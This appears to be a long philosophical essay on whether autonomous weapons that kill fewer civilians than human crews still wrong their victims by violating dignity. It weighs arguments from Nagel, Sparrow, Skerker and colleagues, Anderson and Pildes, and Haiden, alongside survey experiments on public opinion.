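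People who refuse a machine because it is unreliable have reason to improve it and, once it is good enough, to stop refusing. If it then spares more civilians than human crews would, their concern for civilians becomes an argument for using it. Opponents who want a permanent ban need an objection that applies however accurate the machine becomes.

### Why Rosert and Sauer would rest a ban on dignity

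In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the political scientists Rosert and Sauer look for a reason to ban these weapons that would hold even if they made no mistakes. Campaigners won treaties against anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 largely by calling them indiscriminate, meaning that they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. The campaign against autonomous weapons adopted the same argument. Rosert and Sauer share the worry about civilians but think the argument is a poor basis for a ban.

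Rosert and Sauer think campaigners should not base their case for banning autonomous weapons on indiscriminate harm. The practical reason is that this case would collapse if machines learned to distinguish fighters from civilians, and that possibility already draws campaigners into speculative disputes about future technology. Opponents of a ban can also propose using the weapons only where few civilians are present, such as on the high seas or inside a marked "kill box", which would lead to restrictions rather than a ban. The moral reason is that the argument implies that killing soldiers with these weapons is acceptable as long as civilians are safe. Rosert and Sauer reject this because they think the machine reduces any victim, soldier or civilian, to a data point. They want campaigners to say that only humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield.

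Campaigners have good reason to want an argument that better engineering cannot defeat, but that is a weaker reason for anyone else to believe it. The quality of a machine's sensors can neither refute nor confirm the claim that machine killing violates dignity, so its defenders must establish it in some other way. Rosert and Sauer also cite polls in which 55 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71 per cent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI. They expect the dignity argument to appeal to people who feel this largely instinctive resistance. But people who fear malfunctions can give pollsters the same answer as people who would refuse even a faultless machine.

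They also do not explain why the wrong should outweigh the lives saved. They call delegating the decision to kill unacceptable "under any circumstances", but their argument shows at most that it would still be wrong if the machine were perfect. The district's civilians could accept this and still ask why 30 of them should die to prevent that wrong.

### Three obstacles to a ban based on dignity

Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, names three obstacles for "Prohibitionists", who hold that dignity always forbids lethal autonomous weapons. One is that the concept of dignity is contested. Critics have called it useless, or too subjective to carry much moral weight. Kahn thinks they go too far, and treats dignity as a high moral status that rests at least partly on people's capacity to govern their own lives. Rosert and Sauer answer the same complaint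 by pointing out that the law of war relies on other vague concepts, including proportionality and unnecessary suffering. That is fair, but a vague concept works best in clear cases. Torture and slavery clearly violate dignity, whereas it is disputed whether death by an accurate machine in a lawful attack does.

Another obstacle is that Prohibitionists have not agreed on what makes autonomous weapons special. Kahn says they need a property that all uses of these weapons share, that nothing else has, and that is always inconsistent with dignity. An inability to distinguish civilians from fighters does not qualify, because some human soldiers share it and future machines may not. The victim's inability to plead for mercy does not qualify either, because a soldier under artillery fire cannot plead with anyone. Almost by definition, no human chooses the particular victim of an autonomous weapon,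 but Prohibitionists would still have to show that this is always inconsistent with dignity.

Prohibitionists can drop the part of Kahn's requirement that calls for something unique to autonomous weapons, if they are willing to condemn other weapons for the same reason. Heyns thinks similar concerns helped to get landmines banned. But prohibitionists must still claim that every use of an autonomous weapon violates dignity, because a single use that didn't would defeat an absolute ban based on dignity alone.

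The remaining obstacle Kahn raises is that such a ban seems implausible when the weapons could serve a good cause. He imagines an officer in a just war who must capture a position. The only soldiers available will probably attack civilians, whereas advanced machines would distinguish civilians from fighters very accurately. Kahn thinks that dignity permits the officer to send the machines, and requires it if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on the dignity of other civilians. In a final version, the officer has a second company of soldiers who would probably obey the rules, but the machines are even more accurate. Kahn again concludes that the officer must send the machines, if no other consideration counts against it.

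The final version is the closest to the district, but a Prohibitionist would dispute its proviso, because someone who thinks it gravely wrong for a machine to choose the victims will say that another consideration does count against sending it. Kahn grants, for the sake of argument, that killing by machine expresses contempt for enemy fighters. He ranks that wrong below the failure to protect civilians, and admits that he does so "rather dogmatically". He therefore accepts that a wrong may remain however accurate the machine is, but denies that it outweighs the civilians' lives.

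Kahn also argues that dignity counts against refusing the machine. He holds that an act in a just war shows basic respect for human dignity only if, among other things, it minimizes incidental harm to civilians. An army fails this standard if it sends crews who will kill 30 civilians when its machines would kill 20, even if the crews break no law. Prohibitionists can reject the standard, but they then need to explain why dignity protects a fighter from death by machine but does not entitle a civilian to the safer attack. Kahn wrote in 2022 that there were few if any settings in which machines could be expected to outperform well-trained, conscientious soldiers. He nevertheless concluded, contrary to the Prohibitionists, that respect for dignity requires further research into the weapons, because an army might one day have to use a machine that spares more civilians.

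## Being killed by something that cannot regard you as a person

The 200 fighters in the district are lawful targets, and the crews would kill them if the machines did not. On one account, the machines could still wrong them because nobody has thought about the men being killed. A soldier who shoots an enemy has at least taken him to be an enemy, someone whose conduct makes it permissible to shoot him, whereas a machine fires when sensor readings match a target profile.

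Sparrow and others build this explanation on an idea from Nagel's *War and Massacre* (1972). Writing about the Vietnam War, Nagel tried to show that some of the rules of war have a moral basis that does not depend on their usefulness. He contrasts utilitarianism, which is concerned with what will happen, with absolutism, which is concerned with what one is doing to people and limits what one may do to them in pursuit of good outcomes.

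### Hostility between persons

Nagel derives these constraints from the idea that war is a relation between persons. He holds that something about a person must justify any hostile treatment of him. Whatever one does to him intentionally must also be "aimed at him as a subject", meaning that he could recognise the attitude behind it as directed at him.

Suppose a man is throwing grenades at your position. Nagel says that if you fire a machine gun at him, you are treating him as a human being, paradoxical as that sounds, because you are responding to the threat he poses. But suppose you instead shoot his wife and children, who are standing nearby, to distract him so that you can capture him. He might survive, but you would have used his family as a means and attacked him through people who threatened nobody.

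Nagel writes that violence becomes a "purely bureaucratic operation" when the attacker ignores what the victim is or does. He tentatively suggests asking whether the attacker could justify the act to the victim. A soldier with a bayonet could tell his enemy that one of them had to die, but nobody could tell the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government an incentive to surrender.

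The same principle limits how one may attack a legitimate target. Nagel condemns napalm and flamethrowers even against soldiers, because they cause far more pain and disfigurement than stopping a soldier requires. He says such weapons attack the man and not the soldier. He allows that the reasons for breaking a limit may be so weighty and certain that holding to it becomes impossible, but he thinks breaking it is still not all right. The dispute about autonomous weapons is partly about whether they should be condemned on the same grounds.

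### Whether the commander or the machine is the killer

Sparrow thinks that a soldier who applies the rule of distinction properly enters into a relation with the people he might attack. The soldier asks whether a person has a right not to be attacked, and by taking that possibility seriously he acknowledges the person's humanity. Sparrow argues that when a machine selects the target, this relation is missing and, in an important sense, nobody has decided to kill this particular person. This would be true even if the machine always chose correctly.

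He then raises a difficulty for his own argument. It treats the robot as the killer, which seems wrong unless robots become moral agents. One could equally call the robot a tool that an officer uses to kill people, even if it is not yet settled which people. The relation would then hold between the officer and whoever dies, and the officer may well have considered them, at least as "those fighting us in this district".

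Sparrow thinks the objection might be saved, because the more the advocates of these weapons praise their capacity for complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that the officer's intention passes through the machine to the victim. But he suspects that this reply assumes a richer kind of autonomy than he has attributed to the weapons. Some weapons now planned would probably have no agency and would simply carry out the intentions of whoever launched them.

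In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins doubt that a machine could cut the officer off from the victim unless it were a full moral agent. But a full moral agent could itself regard the victim as a person, so no relation would be missing. The objection therefore needs a machine with enough agency to cut the officer off from the victim but not enough to regard the victim as a person.

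An attack dog may be the nearest familiar case. Suppose a handler trains dogs to attack anyone carrying a rifle and releases them into the district, where one of them picks out a man and kills him. The dog is not a moral agent, and most people would say that the handler killed the man. They might also say that the handler never considered him. Sparrow's concession establishes that the commander may be the killer, but a person can kill someone without considering him, so the concession does not fully answer the original complaint.

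### Missiles, mines and shells

Armies already kill people they have never looked at. Sparrow points out that an officer who launches a cruise missile at a target 1,000 kilometres away is very unlikely to know who is there. Landmines and improvised bombs kill whoever triggers them, so when a soldier lays one, it is not yet settled who will die. If a relation of respect can exist between a commander and the people these weapons kill, Sparrow sees no clear reason why it could not exist when the weapon is autonomous.

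Landmines are a poor comparison for defenders of the machines to use. A mine explodes under a soldier, a farmer or a child without any judgment about them, which is plainly wrong on Nagel's principle. Sparrow observes that the analogy might make people more uneasy about mines without making them less uneasy about robots.

Artillery is a harder case for the critics. When a battery shells an enemy trench, the gunners see nobody. An officer has judged that enemy soldiers hold the trench, and each man in it dies because he belongs to the force that holds it. This judgment is crude, but it concerns those men and what they are doing, so it seems to meet Nagel's demand that something about the victims justify the attack. A missile strike on a headquarters rests on the same kind of judgment. Few people think either attack wrongs the soldiers it kills merely because nobody considered them one by one.

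In the district, the commander decides that the army may kill the fighters there, and the machine then classifies each man it meets as a fighter or not. No human judges each man individually, but that is also true when an army shells a trench. The shells kill a man who has just decided to surrender along with the man beside him who is still firing. A machine that examined each person could in principle tell them apart. Someone who accepts the shelling but rejects the machine has to explain why being examined by a machine before being killed is worse than not being examined at all.

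The officer's judgment about the trench is complete before the guns fire, whereas the commander in the district leaves part of the judgment to a device. A critic might object on this ground, but the difference is in who completes the judgment, and we cannot tell from this alone whether the man in the district has received less consideration than the man in the trench. Birnbacher likewise compares autonomous weapons with missiles and piloted drones, though he is discussing the dread they cause civilians.

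### Reducing a person to a category

Critics can also find the wrong in how the machine picks people out. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) accept that an autonomous weapon and a piloted drone may fire the same missile and leave the same burnt bodies, but they think the threat to dignity lies in the targeting process. Image-recognition software receives a picture as numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel. A neural network, a program trained on labelled examples, then predicts what the picture shows and gives its confidence as a percentage. The man it labels an enemy cannot know how the system combined his data to reach that label, and the label may have little to do with who he is or what he intends.

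Renic and Schwarz compare this with earlier systematic killing, but deny that the cases are morally equivalent. Nazi camp guards sorted prisoners by coloured triangles sewn on their uniforms. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by counting bodies, and troops treated anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothing as a potential enemy. An intelligence source said that people hunted in the later American drone programme were "just a 'selector' to an analyst", meaning an identifier in the data.

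All of these were human systems, which makes them awkward evidence for preferring human crews. Renic and Schwarz grant that systems run by people constantly fall short of the standards they want, but object that a machine cannot meet those standards at all, because it cannot weigh anyone's moral worth. But a soldier's capacity to do so does not help the man he shoots if the soldier doesn't use it. If a crew sees only a conical hat, the victim has received no more consideration than a machine would have given him, and he may have a greater complaint, since the crew could have done better. Human crews offer a chance of consideration, and the value of that chance depends on how often soldiers in combat weigh the moral worth of the people they target.

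Some of what Renic and Schwarz say is also about accuracy, such as their warning that software finds patterns where none exist. Sorting people into categories cannot be wrong in itself, because the rule of distinction requires it, and they note that armies have long used uniforms for this purpose. But a soldier wears his uniform and understands it as a sign, which is not true of a statistical pattern in his movements.

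This suggests that the basis of the judgment matters more than whether a person or a machine makes it. Skerker and colleagues read Nagel this way. They say he was concerned with the person attacked, not the killer. On their reading, a man is treated with respect if he is attacked for something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, but not if he is attacked for his ethnicity or his presence in a certain area. A machine that fired only at people who were firing weapons would meet this standard, but a human crew that fired at people for wearing conical hats would not.

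Nagel's text gives some support to both sides. He says that something about the victim must justify the attack, and a machine can track that. He also says that the act should manifest an attitude to the victim, and a machine has no attitudes. If the commander's attitude is enough, Skerker and colleagues are right about what follows from Nagel's principle. If the attitude has to come from whoever picks out the individual, the machine fails to meet the principle, but so do the gunners who shell the trench, since nobody picks out individuals in that case.

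### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make a related argument based on the killer's reasons. In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024), James Simpson summarises it as the claim that deploying these weapons would be wrong even if they came to make moral decisions as well as people do, because they cannot act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. Simpson thinks the argument is unsound.

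Skerker and colleagues explain that, on the leading views, acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, which a machine probably lacks. If so, a machine that killed exactly the right people would still have killed each of them for no reason of its own. This matters in the just war tradition, which since Augustine has cared about why soldiers kill as well as whom they kill. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser compare such a machine to a sociopathic soldier who is not moved by moral reasons. They accept that some sociopaths will get into any army, but think it would be far worse to adopt a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight.

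Human crews do not always meet this standard either. One soldier may shoot a man out of hatred for his ethnic group, and the man may happen to be a fighter. Another may panic and fire at a shape in a doorway that turns out to be a gunman taking aim. Both have shot a lawful target, but the first did so for the wrong reason. The second was trying to stay alive, a reason Nagel's soldier with the bayonet could share, but he did not stop to consider the man any more than a machine would have.

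Skerker and colleagues add that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for the wrong ones. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further and argues that it is better to send weapons that cannot act for the wrong reason than troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one.

That conclusion does not follow merely from the fact that soldiers are imperfect. Suppose that the crews in the district kill 180 fighters for the right reasons and 20 out of hatred, while the machines kill all 200 for no reason. If we consider only reasons, the crews do better unless a killing out of hatred is more than ten times as bad as a killing for no reason. It might be that much worse if killing for no reason is only a slight wrong, but then it is hard to see how avoiding 200 such wrongs could justify the deaths of ten civilians.

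Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that other considerations can outweigh their objection. They consider a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians, and admit that their objection would apply to it but not to an ordinary mine, because only the intelligent mine chooses whom to kill. They reply that one must weigh the objection against the civilians whom the intelligent mine would spare. They say the same of autonomous weapons in general, which an army might be right to use if they were significantly better than soldiers, for example because they made fewer mistakes. They therefore accept premise 3 of the argument for refusal, that the machine commits a wrong of its own, but accept premise 4 only in some cases.

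### A right that soldiers give up only to other people

Skerker and colleagues think death by machine would wrong a fighter because he has not given up his right not to be attacked by a machine. They argue that people who enlist give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers, and gain permission to attack them in return. But a soldier can give up this right only to someone capable of holding such a permission, which requires understanding the value of human life and when to hold back. A machine lacks this understanding, and an enemy soldier cannot pass his permission on to it. They compare him to a tax accountant, who may read a client's papers but may not send them to another firm, and to an executive, who cannot hand over a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter.

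This account has the advantage of not ruling out rifles and artillery, because the soldier who fires them does the targeting. Its weak point is the comparison with the accountant, who may surely run the client's papers through software. If an autonomous weapon is more like software than like another firm, the soldier has used his permission himself and not passed it on. Skerker and colleagues say the machine does the targeting, but Sparrow found he could not take that for granted. Skerker and colleagues present their account as explaining why so many people find these weapons repugnant, and they take no position on whether such objections defeat the case based on outcomes.

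### What the fighters and the civilians could say

All these accounts fit the 200 fighters best. The army will kill them lawfully whichever force it sends, so they can complain only about how they die. If they are the people whom the machines wrong, ten more civilians die to spare them that wrong. Human beings kill the fighters instead, and the fighters live no longer as a result.

Suppose the commander follows Nagel's suggestion and tries to justify his choice to a woman whom one of the crews has fatally wounded. He would have to tell her that he held back machines that would have put her at less risk because the men shooting at his army were entitled to have a person kill them. She would have little reason to accept this. If he had used the machines, he could tell a dying fighter, "You were shooting at us, and this weapon was less likely to hit your neighbours." The fighter might resent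 it, but the commander would be citing something the fighter did. The remark about the neighbours might not satisfy Nagel on its own, because he distrusts justifications that appeal only to the benefit of others, though he does let a rescuer tell someone he is leaving behind that he has to save the rest.

Perhaps using the machines wrongs the 20 civilians as well. Some of them would die as an accepted side effect of attacks on fighters. Nobody aims at such people, whether crews or machines attack, and Nagel's principle concerns what one does to people intentionally. The attacker owes them a proportionality judgment and care in choosing the means. A human commander can provide both and still send the machines. But if he left it to the machines to weigh each strike against its likely civilian deaths, civilians could complain that nobody had considered them.

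Skerker and colleagues give a reason for treating side-effect deaths differently. They think that civilians whose own army fights for them accept the risk of dying in proportionate attacks by enemy soldiers, and that no machine can have permission to kill civilians. But they say civilians accept this risk because they want their own army to protect them and the enemy's to harm them as little as possible. A machine that killed fewer civilians than a crew would serve those aims better, so it is unclear why civilians would accept the risk from the crew and not the smaller risk from the machine.

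Others among the 20 would die by mistake, like the labourer whose metal pipe looks like a rifle. If a soldier killed him, the soldier's regard for him would consist of a false belief, and his hostility would be aimed at a fighter who was not there. This weakens the claim that a soldier's mistake respects the labourer more than a machine's does, even if the soldier asked himself whether the man was a fighter, understood what it would mean to be wrong, and could have realised the truth.

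The labourer had a strong interest in the soldier's attention, because it might have saved him. If a machine is less likely to mistake him for a fighter, he could reasonably give up that attention for a better chance of living. The fighter's chances don't improve, because the army kills the same 200 fighters either way. He only loses whatever consideration the crew would have shown him.

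## What handing the decision to a machine says about its victims

The commander, rather than the machines, may be the one who killed the fighters in the district, and he may have considered them as much as an artillery officer considers the men in a trench. Sparrow could not rule this out, so he has another argument that allows for it. The commander could have sent people to kill the fighters but chose machines, and that choice may itself express contempt for them. If so, the fighters suffer an expressive wrong, separate from the harm of being killed.

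### How an act can express an attitude that nobody feels

Anderson and Pildes develop this idea in *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), arguing that people ought to act in ways that express the right attitudes towards others, such as respect or concern. Someone's attitude shows in the reasons they act on. Suppose one man doesn't visit his mother in hospital because he has a contagious illness, and another doesn't visit his because he finds hospitals unpleasant. Only the second man is callous, because he treats his own comfort as a good enough reason to leave his mother alone.

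The wrong is separate from the harm. If your neighbours toss beer bottles onto your lawn, you have litter to pick up and they have also been rude to you. If the wind blows the same bottles out of their bin and onto your lawn, you have just as much litter but nobody has been rude.

The wrong also does not depend on what anyone feels. Legislators who take the vote from black citizens merely to please white constituents may feel no contempt themselves, but Anderson and Pildes say the law they pass expresses it. A white man who arrives at a hotel and drops his car keys into the hands of a black man in a business suit insults him, even if he sincerely says he meant no offence. People are responsible for the public meaning of their acts, which we find by asking how those acts fit with the community's other practices and its history.

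American courts have sometimes reasoned this way. Richmond, Virginia, annexed land, reducing the black share of its population from 52 to 42 per cent. It then divided its council elections into wards, which gave black voters power in proportion to their numbers. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that, with the wards in place, the annexation had no unlawful effect, but that it would still be invalid if the city had meant to discriminate. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to examine the city's purpose.

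Hellman (2014), in *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect*, thinks discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which requires both expressing that they are less worthy of concern or respect and having the power to put them down. A powerless person can insult somebody but cannot demean them, just as an employee can tell his boss what to do but cannot give her an order. Montgomery demeaned Rosa Parks by requiring her to move to the back of a segregated bus, even if she never felt inferior. The meaning of a seating rule depends on its setting, and a rule that puts teenagers at the back of a school bus, for example, expresses no disrespect for them. Hellman still thinks the meaning is objective, so a court has to judge it and cannot simply ask the people affected how they feel.

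An army that can send machines into the district has power over the people there, but it is less clear whether sending them expresses that the fighters are worth less than other people. Hellman's account concerns discrimination, so applying it means comparing how a state treats different groups. If a state sent machines against foreign insurgents but insisted that human officers confront armed criminals at home, the difference would look like a judgment that foreigners are worth less. If the state used machines against every armed enemy, it would not be making that distinction, and the objection would need some other support.

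### Sparrow's argument from convention

Sparrow looks for that support in shared ideas about respect. He takes from Nagel the principle that a soldier must respect the humanity even of an enemy he may kill. Like Nagel, he points out that convention partly settles what counts as respect. What people regard as inhumane treatment of a prisoner or desecration of a corpse varies with their time and society, but the duty to respect the enemy is much less open to revision.

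The example of mutilating a corpse matters because it separates disrespect from suffering. The rules of war allow a soldier to use weapons that leave his enemy dying of burns or bleeding to death, but forbid him to mutilate the corpse. The dead man feels nothing, so Sparrow concludes that mutilation is wrong because it expresses profound disrespect for him.

Sparrow also draws on a survey that found many people hostile to letting robots kill human beings. He thinks this is most likely because they feel it would disrespect the value of a human life. To make someone liable to death by robot, he writes, is "to treat them like vermin". If most people understand the practice this way, then convention has made it disrespectful, and a commander who sends the machines disrespects the fighters whatever he privately thinks of them.

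Defenders of the weapons reply that a Hellfire missile kills a man in the same way whether it comes from a helicopter, a piloted drone or an autonomous one. Sparrow answers that if the machine is the commander's means of killing, the weapon is the whole machine, not only the missile. This seems right, because two identical deaths can express different things, just as bottles on a lawn can be an insult or an accident.

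Sparrow admits that because the argument relies on convention, the case against the weapons is "(much) weaker" than their critics might prefer. He still thinks it can justify a treaty that bans them as evil in themselves. He finds it quite unsettling to use a treaty to make a weapon evil in itself, since such a weapon is supposed to be evil whatever the law says. But he notes that people also argued over chemical weapons before they came to see them as morally unacceptable.

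### Whether the act has a single meaning

Conventions can change, and Sparrow accepts that his argument would no longer hold if this one did. Artillery and submarines once caused revulsion that faded as they became familiar. He suspects that people will grow more outraged by killer robots, because they will want to preserve the line between humans and machines. But if he is wrong, an army could remove the objection to its machines by using them for long enough.

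This does not show that the machines would wrong nobody in the meantime, since a word that insults people now is an insult even if it will be harmless in fifty years. But it does suggest that people can try to change a convention that leads to deaths, instead of accepting the deaths indefinitely. Refusing to shake hands is ordinarily rude, but in spring 2020 it stopped being rude within weeks because everyone knew the reason. A government could likewise explain that it sends machines because they kill fewer civilians.

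The man with the contagious illness suggests the same thing. Suppose now that his mother is immune and he stays away to protect the other patients on her ward. She gains nothing from his absence, just as the fighters gain nothing from the machines' accuracy, but nobody would say that he holds her in contempt. Sparrow's argument covers every use of the weapons only if their meaning stays the same whatever the commander's reason. Some practices do keep their meaning in this way. Montgomery could not have made its buses respectful by announcing that segregation prevented fights. But the segregated bus was part of a whole system that treated black people as inferior, and autonomous weapons do not obviously belong to anything similar.

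Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, gives an example of an act with two plausible meanings. A newspaper sends a critic who cannot appreciate music to review a piano concert. Although she does her job earnestly, Haiden thinks the newspaper has wronged the pianist by choosing her. Yet the pianist might be pleased, because the critic has many readers and could help his career. Haiden concludes that the act's meaning depends on which aspect of it one attends to and what story one wants to tell.

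The comparison is a little too favorable to the machines, because the pianist stands to benefit from the critic, while the machines benefit civilians, not the fighters. Haiden also makes interpretation sound freer than it is. Anderson and Pildes would say that some stories fit a community's practices better than others, so an opponent of the weapons can answer that the vermin story fits best.

The comparison with killing vermin fits some machines better than others. People who kill rats don't offer them a chance to surrender, and nobody has to account for the deaths. Haiden suggests that designers could make machines stop attacking anyone who surrenders. He thinks surrendering to a machine might even be more dignified than surrendering to soldiers, who sometimes abuse or kill their captives. He also proposes that the army count and evaluate the deaths its machines cause, and that the people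 who launch them justify the decision. An army that did all this would not be treating its enemies as vermin in any ordinary sense. It might be disrespecting them in some other way, but a critic would have to explain how.

It is also unclear which weapons the supposed convention covers. The political scientist Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, describes the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that a pilot usually fires at a target beyond visual range, relying on radar data. After launch, the missile finds the target with its own radar. Horowitz says people do not consider it inherently problematic, and he does not class it as autonomous, because the pilot chooses what to attack. Perhaps the insult begins only when the machine makes that choice, but the public has not clearly settled on this line, which even philosophers and diplomats find hard to draw.

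### What refusing the machine expresses

An army that refuses to use its machines also expresses something about the victims. Anderson and Pildes insist that nobody can care about people properly while ignoring what happens to them, and they call it absurd to think that an expressive theory leaves out consequences. If the army sends crews into the district instead of machines, ten more civilians die. Their relatives could reasonably say the army has shown how little those lives mattered to it.

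Haiden describes a similar tension in humanitarian wars. Western governments justify these wars by saying that every human being deserves equal protection, but they undermine that principle by fighting from the air, which protects their own soldiers and endangers the civilians they came to help.

The commander could reply that he holds the machines back because he respects the fighters, not because he thinks little of the civilians. His reason matters, as it did in the hospital. Unlike the teenagers in another of Anderson and Pildes's examples, who blare a car horn at night without a thought for the neighbours, he has thought about the civilians and decided that other considerations come first. One way to test what his decision expresses is to ask whether he would make it if the 10,000 civilians were his own country's citizens. If he would then send the machines, his refusal expresses that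 foreign civilians are less worthy of concern, which is part of what Hellman means by demeaning people. If he would refuse in both cases, his refusal may still be wrong, but it would be harder to call it contempt.

There may be an expressive objection to each option, but Anderson and Pildes say these objections cannot be added up along with the deaths, because expressive harms and other harms do not belong on one scale. They think people should first make sure that they are acting on the right attitudes, and then promote others' interests within those limits. This view does not by itself rule out the machines, because the right attitudes include concern for the civilians as well as the fighters. A critic would still have to show that sending the machines is incompatible with caring properly about everyone in the district.

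### Whether one would desecrate a corpse to save a life

Mutilating a corpse is a useful example for Sparrow because it is wrong without hurting the dead person. For the same reason, it is a poor model for a wrong that is supposed to outweigh lives. Suppose a dead fighter has swallowed the key to a bomb, and a civilian will die unless a soldier cuts the body open. Almost everyone would tell the soldier to cut. Arguably this isn't desecration, because he does it to save a life and not to show contempt. So suppose instead that a kidnapper will shoot a hostage unless the soldier cuts the ears off the body on camera, and that the kidnapper will keep his word. This is desecration by any standard, but it would still be hard to tell the hostage's family that the soldier should have refused.

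A different case is more favourable to the critics. An army lines a road with mutilated bodies to frighten the remaining fighters into surrender, and this saves ten civilians. Many people would forbid it even if they were sure it would save the ten. But the army saves lives through its contempt for the dead, because the display frightens the fighters by degrading the bodies. The machines in the district save civilians by being more accurate, and they would save just as many if nobody saw anything disrespectful in them. In that respect the commander is closer to the soldier who needs the key.

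Killing by machine still differs from cutting open a corpse in two ways that favour the critics. First, using the machines would wrong 200 fighters to save ten civilians, or 20 for each life saved. But most people would probably accept cutting open 20 bodies to save one person, so the number alone may not matter much. Second, the fighters are alive when the army sends the machines against them, and people generally think it worse to degrade a living prisoner than a corpse. If killing by machine is a much graver wrong than desecration, avoiding it might justify losing some lives, but the example of the corpse gives no reason to think that it is.

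The law of war bans mutilating the dead without exception. But soldiers almost never have to choose between respecting a body and saving someone, so an absolute rule does little harm. A ban on autonomous weapons would lead to more deaths in every battle where the machines were the safer choice.

### What survey experiments have found

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, ran the survey behind Sparrow's claim about public hostility to find out whether Americans were as revolted by "killer robots" as Human Rights Watch had claimed. The question has some legal importance because the Martens Clause appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" in cases the treaties on war do not cover, and campaigners cite opinion polls in support of a ban. About 55 per cent of American adults opposed the weapons. Carpenter (2013) reports in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* that military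 personnel, veterans and people with family in the military were more opposed than the general public, and that troops on active duty were the most opposed of all. This is some evidence that the objection does not come only from civilians with no idea of combat. But soldiers might oppose the weapons because they distrust the equipment, not because they think it insults the enemy.

Horowitz later repeated a version of her question in a survey experiment for the journal *Research & Politics*, randomly giving respondents different versions of a scenario so that differences in their answers would reflect differences between the versions. He found that opposition weakened substantially when the autonomous weapon had greater military utility than the alternatives. Carpenter criticised his study in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), and Horowitz replied in *Building social science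 knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that her "path-breaking" survey had been his starting point. His result is only indirect evidence about the district, where the machines have no military advantage and differ only in killing fewer civilians.

In a later experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) asked 999 US citizens to choose whether a commander should send a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one on a UN-mandated operation against insurgents. Each person first read one of five versions of the scenario, which varied the risk that each drone would hit the wrong target and whether military leaders were explicitly held responsible for civilian deaths.

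Respondents were at first substantially averse to the autonomous drone, but their preferences shifted rapidly and significantly in its favour when they read that it was even slightly less likely to misidentify a target. Making officers explicitly responsible had no detectable effect. In a follow-up with the same people, Rosendorf and colleagues found only limited evidence that those who worried about human dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons. With five versions there were perhaps 200 people in each group, so a difference of less than about ten percentage points between two groups would be hard to distinguish from chance. A small effect of responsibility could therefore have gone undetected, while the effect of accuracy was large enough to show clearly.

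The large shift is surprising because earlier experiments had found that people forgive human errors more readily than machine errors and often prefer a human expert even when an algorithm does better. Patients, for example, tend to prefer a doctor's advice because they think an algorithm will overlook what is unique about them. That worry resembles the complaint that a machine reduces its target to a data point, but it did not stop people from choosing the more accurate weapon in the drone scenario.

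### What opinion can show about an expressive wrong

These findings weaken Sparrow's interpretation of the public's hostility. He took it as a sign that people see killing by robot as disrespectful, but much of it seems to come from a belief that robots make more mistakes. That belief does not explain all of the hostility, since only 42 per cent of opponents in one poll that Rosendorf and colleagues cite worried about technical malfunctions.

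The experiment cannot show how many people see disrespect in the weapons, because the researchers asked which drone participants preferred. A participant might think that the autonomous drone wrongs its victims and still choose it to spare civilians. That person accepts premise 3 of the argument for refusal but not premise 4, and the researchers would record a preference for the machine. The result does suggest that few Americans think any such wrong is serious enough to justify additional mistaken killings.

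People can also be mistaken about what their own practices express. Anderson and Pildes point out that American men once routinely complimented female colleagues on their looks, and most people thought this respectful. Feminists argued that the habit treated women as decoration rather than as serious workers. Anderson and Pildes think it was insulting even before most people recognised it. On their view, even a unanimous poll for or against accurate machines would not prove whether the machines were respectful.

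Sparrow cannot set polls aside so easily, because he argues that killing by machine is disrespectful partly because people widely understand it to be. A 55 per cent majority is weak evidence of a shared convention. If only 55 per cent of people objected to mutilating the dead, we would say that society was divided. An Ipsos poll across several countries found about 61 per cent opposed, which is a larger majority but still far from general agreement. The views of the fighters' own community presumably matter too, since a gesture that seems contemptuous to one side may mean little to the other.

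A better survey would tell respondents that a crew and a machine make the same mistakes, ask whether sending the machine shows disrespect for the people it kills, and only then ask which the army should send. It would also ask about artillery and cruise missiles. If respondents found those equally disrespectful, Sparrow would have to condemn much of modern warfare along with the robots. If they objected only to the machine, he would have evidence for a convention, which the existing polls do not supply.

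## The human decider's conscience and the burden of killing

Most of the arguments so far concern a wrong done to the people whom the machines kill. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) argues instead that an otherwise lawful killing by machine does not violate the victim's dignity, but that handing such decisions to machines violates the dignity of the living.

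Saxon points out that the law of war has never required soldiers to give an enemy a reason before shooting him. International courts also tend to treat killing and degradation as separate wrongs. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, for example, held that murder is not in itself an outrage upon personal dignity. Such rulings define particular crimes, so they do not settle the moral question, but they weaken the claim that existing law condemns death by machine as undignified.

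In defending the dignity of the living, Saxon argues that people acquire judgment by making hard decisions and reflecting on them afterwards. He expects autonomous weapons to operate too fast for anyone to follow their reasoning or step in. An operator could read the machine's records later, but Saxon thinks the meaning of the decision would be lost. He argues that people who stopped making such decisions would gradually become less able to make them, which he regards as a surrender of human dignity. He does not object to autopilots, because holding an aircraft at a set altitude takes little moral thought. He admits that leaving decisions about killing to soldiers may sometimes mean that more people die, and answers with Heyns's view that dignity must sometimes override the right to life.

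Haiden replies that moral agents still decide whether to launch the machines, just as generals and politicians far from the battlefield make moral decisions now. In the district, the commander must still judge whether the ground is worth 20 civilian deaths, where the machines may go and when to call them back. But the crews would no longer make judgments about particular people. A violation of dignity requires treating someone as a mere thing, and it is also unclear why a commander who chooses to give up those judgments treats anyone on his own side that way.

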